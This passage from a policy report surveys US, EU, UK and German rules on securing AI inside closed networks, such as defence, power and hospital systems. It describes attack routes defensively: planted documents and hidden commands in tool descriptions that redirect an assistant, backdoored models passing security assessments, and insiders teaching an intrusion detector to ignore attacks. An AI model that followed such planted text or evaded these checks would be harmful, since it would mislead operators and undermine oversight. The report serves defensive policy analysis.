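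The ban doesn't establish that the models it permits are safe. An attacker could still try to poison an American model through documents published online. Enforcing the ban also requires knowing a model's origin. A company can fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model and release it under a new name, so the import team needs a trustworthy record of the base model, which a virus scan can't provide.

Using only American open-weight models also means giving up some capability, because the best American one lags behind the best Chinese one. The gap probably matters little for an archive of informants' names, but it might matter more to an agency that wants to search its own secret code for flaws.

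### The September 2026 software instruction

Rules for ordinary software are much firmer. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September and binds the whole department, although offices can apply for exceptions. All software on the department's networks must have machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how its developers built it and how secure it is. Staff must keep monitoring it for new flaws, and suppliers must report critical or actively exploited ones within a period that the chief information officer sets.

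The instruction would probably have helped against the LiteLLM compromise. The attackers uploaded packages that didn't match the public source code, so they would have struggled to provide a genuine build record for them. This protection depends on somebody checking the record before installing the package.

It might have done less against the XZ Utils backdoor. Before using an open-source project, staff must now consider who controls it, whether foreign adversaries could influence it and how its main contributors have behaved. XZ Utils depended on very few people, which should have raised concern. But the attacker had already earned the project's trust, so a review of past behaviour could have wrongly reassured staff.

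The instruction also makes the tailoring guide compulsory for AI services used by teams that write the department's own software. These teams may use a service only if its developers followed the guide's AI security requirements and officials have approved it. This is odd because the guide is a list of measures to choose from, not a fixed standard. A person must also review any AI-written change to code that affects security or safety. These rules apply to a coding assistant but not to the supply officer's document assistant.

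Staff must also set performance benchmarks for every AI-enabled capability, test the capability against them before deployment and keep monitoring it. Software projects must run continuous or periodic simulated attacks, which partly addresses Courtney's complaint that a system could pass the department's tests without undergoing one. Testers could use either requirement to find out how an assistant handles planted documents, but DoW doesn't tell them to. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they enter acquisition or operational use.

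The instruction is part of a wider change in how the department approves systems. In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase process from design to operations that is meant to replace slow, paper-based reviews with automation and constant monitoring. It is unclear how much the construct has changed approvals for AI. The tailoring guide came out two months before the announcement, and a year after it the software instruction still referred to Assess Only for evidence about security controls.

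Constant monitoring should catch a stolen account or an unpatched server sooner than an annual review would. It may not catch a false depot report, because the assistant would be working normally when it read the report and repeated the error. The department would also need monitors that compare the assistant's answers with known facts.

### How intelligence agencies approve systems

Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, which makes each agency's head responsible for accepting the risk of its systems, usually through a designated official. Under the directive, agencies should also accept each other's security assessments where they can. The approval process resembles DoD's and draws on the same catalogue of controls. The directive is a general policy for computer systems, issued in 2008, 14 years before ChatGPT.

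DoW's software instruction does not change the Director of National Intelligence's authority over intelligence systems. A military intelligence office may therefore have to work out which rules apply to an assistant that uses both ordinary military records and compartmented reports. The under secretary for intelligence is supposed to issue policy on applying the instruction to such cases.

Newer measures have two competing aims, faster adoption and better security. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Meanwhile, Lawfare reports that section 6601 of the 2026 act requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from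 theft or sabotage by foreign states. That guidance may help agencies choose safer models, but it is not a rule for approving them.

Intelligence agencies may also have classified rules on AI, so a gap in the public rules is weaker evidence of a real gap for them than for the rest of the department.

### Testing the rules on five internal routes

An attacker inside the boundary could act through documents, models, software, tools or people. The table shows which public US defence rules cover each route.

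| Route | Binding | Advisory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Limits on who may read and handle them | General input checks and labels | A check for planted text, and a record of who wrote each passage |
| Models | A security assessment, and the ban on certain foreign products | Controls against poisoning, tampering and theft | A required test for backdoors or prompt injection |
| Software | Component lists, build evidence and monitoring for flaws | Further controls in the tailoring guide | No major gap on paper |
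| Tools | The software rules, and agreements with outside systems | Limited permissions | A review of tool descriptions and of what a model may do with each tool |
| Insiders | Vetting and monitoring of people on classified networks | Two-person approval of changes | Equivalent rules for the model |

Documents have the weakest protection. Suppose a supplier's manual with a forged pressure limit reaches the supply officer's network through the normal import route. Binding rules determine who may open it, and a scanner checks it for malicious code. No public rule requires anyone to confirm the limit or keep the supplier's name attached when a clerk copies the paragraph containing it into a report. Biba described this imbalance between detailed rules for secrecy and few rules for integrity in 1977.

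A backdoored model could also pass the assessment. Its team would have to document its source and submit scan results, and these checks would catch an altered file or a banned product. But a model trained on poisoned data could still have a valid signature, a reputable American developer and good test scores. The assessment is binding, but assessors largely decide what to look for. Because backdoor scanners are so unreliable, a compulsory scan might add less protection than a rule limiting what any model can do by itself.

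The rules cover a tool's program better than its description. The unit converter from the earlier example would need a list of components and a security check, and it could meet both requirements even if its description contained a command for the model to double every order. Reviewers who followed the software instruction exactly would have no particular reason to consider whether the description could influence the ordering tool.

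The rules on insiders are written for people, and most insider-threat programmes don't cover the assistant, even though it may read more files in a day than any employee reads in a year. For human insiders, the guide suggests requiring two people to approve important changes. This would stop one rogue administrator from replacing the model, but not one of the 900 depot staff from filing a false report, because filing reports is their job.

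Better rules would also need people able to apply them. The tailoring guide repeatedly refers teams to the Responsible AI Toolkit, produced by the Pentagon's digital and AI office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's auditors, found staffing and coordination problems in that office's responsible AI work. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. If each took a specialist two weeks to assess properly, the work would occupy about 16 people for a year, not counting new models and repeat assessments.

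Authorising officials could close some of the gaps without waiting for Congress or a new policy. DoD already advises developers to agree with the official on what a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. An official could refuse to approve the supply officer's assistant until testers had planted false documents in a copy of the system and counted how many answers changed. The official could also require the same test after any change to the model, its tools or its document sources. Another service could reuse the method but would have to repeat the test on its own documents.

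## Security rules for infrastructure, business and other governments

A Pentagon official can refuse to let an AI system run until its owners have shown that it is secure. Hospitals, banks and water companies usually don't answer to an official with that power. Their duties come from laws, which regulators can enforce with fines, and from contracts, which customers can enforce in court. Most of the specific advice on AI security is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

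### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Federal agencies must use it, while other organisations can choose to. NIST is now writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to generative AI, predictive AI, agents and AI developers.

The work is running late. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay on predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, and planned a full draft by the end of June. In late October, the project's page still listed nothing newer than the outline. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

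The overlay on agents comes last in the series, which NIST hopes to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. This order is awkward because NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that act with limited human supervision. NIST may also have to revise the outline, because it matches controls to attacks in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, and a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out on 9 November.

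Two of the controls NIST is considering are relevant to planted documents. One restricts a system's inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and the other records where components and data came from. The outline gives only their names, without explaining how to apply them to AI. Restricting inputs would do little for the supply officer, because a false depot report comes from a trusted source in an approved format.

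NIST explains a third control, which checks incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This may suit a predictive model that reads mostly numbers, but it suits a document assistant less well because an instruction hidden in a manual is ordinary English. David C's article for the UK's NCSC warns against treating prompt injection and SQL injection as alike.

The advice on accounts is more useful for agents. NIST suggests giving each automated service its own identity and restricting it to particular datasets, models and computers. This would limit what a fooled agent could reach, though the agent could still misuse anything it was allowed to reach. NIST also warns that a small configuration change can greatly alter a model's behaviour, and suggests scanning for vulnerabilities after any significant change to the model. Such a scan would not detect that a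 change had made the model more likely to follow hidden instructions.

In the outline's 11 worked examples, NIST adds explanations and, in one case, suggests when to scan, but it doesn't change what any control requires. NIST also assumes that a security failure would do only moderate harm, so the operator of a city's water supply would have to decide for itself what else to do. NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

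### Data as part of the supply chain

NIST's other project, the Cyber AI Profile, sets out broader security goals. Its first draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), treats everything a model reads as part of its supply chain, including what it reads after training. Megas and colleagues want organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. By that standard, if a depot clerk pastes a supplier's paragraph into a report, the paragraph is a supply-chain component and should stay labelled with the supplier's name. The public US defence rules have no such requirement.

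Megas and colleagues also want buyers to examine a supplier's trustworthiness, training methods and tests before signing a contract, and to make sure its training data is open to inspection. Few developers of open-weight models could meet the last condition, and a company that downloads a free model has little power to insist on it.

One attack would work well for an insider. A company may use a model to spot intruders on its network and let the model keep learning from daily activity. An attacker can set off the alarm repeatedly without doing any damage, until the model learns to treat the activity as normal. An air gap doesn't prevent this if the attacker is already inside. The company could stop the model from learning on live traffic, or check the data before the model learns from it.

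The Profile is also unfinished. NIST planned the next draft for 2026, but after three workshops in the spring the agency was still reviewing comments on the first draft, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*.

NIST's advice could still become binding through contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Pentagon has often required its contractors to follow NIST standards. The firm expects the Pentagon to consider the AI guidance when it writes a new security requirement. A software company might then have to follow the Profile for its military customers but could still treat it as optional for its hospital customers.

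### AI in power stations and waterworks

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical machinery, such as pumps, valves and generators. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice on using AI with this equipment. The advice uses the Purdue model, which divides an industrial company's systems into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5.

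Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3. Language models usually run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The main design advice is for the plant to push data out to the AI system, preferably over a one-way link, so that the AI system has no standing connection into the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI system then can't use that link to reach the plant's pumps.

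Bad advice can still return to the plant through an engineer who reads it. CISA therefore recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. Engineers at the two gas power plants already take measurements before they act on their assistant's suggestions. This safeguard is stronger than most available for documents, because somebody can measure a pump's temperature, while the supply officer has no such easy way to check whether a foreign port's berth is open.

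Exporting data reduces secrecy. A single pressure reading soon loses its value, but a model trained on thousands of readings may retain their patterns for years. A central store of plant data could also help an attacker plan physical damage.

CISA and its partners want operators' contracts to require suppliers to disclose where their products contain AI, tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and let customers switch AI features off. Operators should also ask whether a product can work without constant internet access. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that needs a connection, so an operator that doesn't ask may have to choose between opening its boundary and losing features it paid for.

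### How NERC CIP and IEC 62443 use zones

US electricity companies also have binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which have the force of law once federal regulators approve them. Violations can bring penalties of more than $1 million a day. Companies rate their control systems by how badly a failure could affect the grid, and put the networked parts of the higher-rated systems inside an "electronic security perimeter". Traffic across the perimeter must pass through a controlled access point. The company must record a reason for the access it permits and block everything else.

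IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, applies the same idea within a site. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, which are connected by communication links called conduits. It then sets a target level of protection for each zone. The highest level is meant to withstand attackers with great skill and resources. The series is voluntary, but plant owners can require it in contracts with equipment suppliers.

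Both sets of rules work well for traditional equipment. A pump controller, for example, accepts a short list of commands from a few known machines, so a firewall can allow those commands and reject the rest.

### A model that reads from several zones

Suppose a water company has three zones. The control zone holds pump readings, the maintenance zone holds manuals and work orders, and the office zone holds email. The company lets one assistant read from all three and write work orders in the maintenance zone. A reviewer approves every link, because each connects known machines for a recorded purpose.

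A false email from a supplier can now cause the assistant to order the wrong seal for a pump. The office zone never sends anything directly to the maintenance zone, so the firewall between them has nothing to block. In IEC 62443 terms, the model has become a conduit between the two zones that the zone diagram doesn't show.

The number of these hidden links grows quickly as zones are added. An assistant that can read from and write to five zones needs ten approved flows, one in each direction for each zone. Those flows create 20 hidden links, because they connect each of the five zones to the other four through the assistant.

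It is hard to choose a zone for an assistant that reads both sensitive plant data and unreliable emails, because of the old conflict between confidentiality and integrity. IEC 62443 lets an operator set separate targets for the two. A high integrity target makes a zone harder to tamper with, but emails that enter the zone may still be false.

| Where the assistant runs | Advantage | Disadvantage |
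|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Pump readings stay where they are | Emails and manuals must enter the most protected zone |
| Office zone | Nothing has to enter the control zone | Readings leave it, and staff must carry advice back |
| A zone of its own | The company can inspect all its traffic in one place | Inspection won't catch a plausible false statement |
| A separate assistant in each zone | No model carries text between zones | Nobody gets an answer that combines readings with manuals |

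CISA favours placing the AI in the office zone, sending data out to it from the plant, and having a person decide what to do with its answers. The water company could follow this advice by having the assistant draft work orders for an engineer to check and enter.

NERC CIP might not directly cover such an assistant at an electricity company. Its strictest rules are for equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and an assistant that advises on next month's maintenance would probably fall outside them. The secrecy rules would still require the company to protect any sensitive network diagrams in the assistant's document store.

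### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must protect these systems against AI-specific attacks, including poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention document stores, but it probably covers a passage planted in one, because that is an input designed to cause a mistake. It is less clear how far a provider must plan for an employee who plants the passage using a valid account.

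A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so an air gap does not exempt it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. An assistant that only searches manuals would usually not be high-risk.

Keeping a system in-house can add to an organisation's duties. A company that develops a high-risk system for its own use counts as the provider, so it has the obligations that an outside supplier would otherwise have.

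Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. Some other parts of the Act took effect on 2 December 2026, including new prohibitions and a transparency duty for older systems that generate content, according to the Slovenian regulator's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

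For high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, the duties generally apply only once their design changes significantly, although public authorities face a final deadline. An industrial company that runs the same system for ten years could therefore avoid Article 15 for most of that time. It would also have a reason to put off a redesign, even one that improved security.

Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. The supply officer's assistant would be outside the Act even if the officer served in an EU country's armed forces. If a civilian port authority adopted the same software for a high-risk purpose, the Act would apply to that use.

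### The UK code and its ETSI standard

The UK has relied on voluntary guidance. In January 2025 the government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which has 13 principles. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later a European Standard, EN 304 223. CISA and its partners refer infrastructure operators to TS 104 223, but caution that international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

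The code distinguishes between what an organisation "shall" do and what it "should" do. Even a "shall" applies only to an organisation that claims to follow the code or must do so under a contract.

Under one provision especially relevant to closed systems, developers and operators are to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and data sources, internal or external. The supply officer's assistant would need a reason for its access to the depot database, just as it would for access to a website. Under another provision, developers who train on public data are to record how they obtained it, because they may discover poisoned material only after training. That record could help trace a backdoor after its discovery, provided the developer shared the record with customers.

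### Patient data and the accuracy of answers

Rules on where data may go are often firmer than rules on AI. Since July 2024, section 393 of Book V of Germany's Social Code has restricted how hospitals and health insurers use cloud services for patient data. The data must stay in the European Economic Area or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has formally found adequate. The cloud provider also needs a current audit report showing that it meets C5, a government catalogue of cloud security controls.

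A German hospital therefore can't send patient records to a cloud AI service that lacks the report. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, as the one in Bonn does, it doesn't need a cloud provider's report for that model. The law makes local models more attractive, though it doesn't require them.

Running the model locally satisfies the location rule and reduces the risk of a leak, but the hospital has other duties under the General Data Protection Regulation. It must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and its security measures must preserve integrity as well as confidentiality. If a patient's file contains a forged letter stating that the patient has no allergy to penicillin, and the hospital's assistant repeats this in a summary, the hospital now holds a dangerous error about the patient and may have broken the law, even though no data has left the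 building.

The regulation covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a forged pressure limit in a pump manual. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states put into their own laws, partly fills this gap. It requires many energy, water and health organisations to manage risks from their suppliers and risks to the integrity of their data. The organisations must work out for themselves what that means for an AI assistant.

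A boundary can fully satisfy a duty about location, because an auditor can confirm where the servers are, but it can't satisfy a duty about integrity by itself. To meet an integrity duty, the hospital would need to know how often its assistant repeats a planted error, which the location rule gives it no reason to measure.

### Audits and surveys

There is little public evidence of how organisations secure AI in practice. A 2024 survey for the UK government found that nearly half of businesses using AI or planning to had no AI-specific security measures. The survey covered businesses in general, and those with closed systems may take more care. It also predates the UK code, so it can't measure the code's effect.

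Auditors have examined power networks for much longer. Staff at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission publish lessons from their NERC CIP audits and have generally found that companies meet most of the requirements. NERC CIP allows connections as long as companies control them, so these findings are consistent with McGurk's 2011 testimony that assessors had never found a fully separate industrial network. The findings suggest that companies take network rules more seriously when a regulator checks them.

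Auditors still learn little about AI from these audits, because they test compliance with the rules as written. A company could control its perimeter perfectly and still have an assistant that repeats any claim in a supplier's email. A C5 report similarly covers the cloud provider's controls but not the answers an assistant gives a hospital from the hospital's own documents.

An auditor could pick 100 answers at random from the assistant's log and ask staff to name the person or company that wrote each source. If staff could name them all, the true share of untraceable answers would very probably be below 3%. Knowing the author wouldn't prove that a source was correct, but staff would know whom to ask about it. A customer or insurer could require this check by contract now, before NIST finishes its drafts or Article 15 applies.
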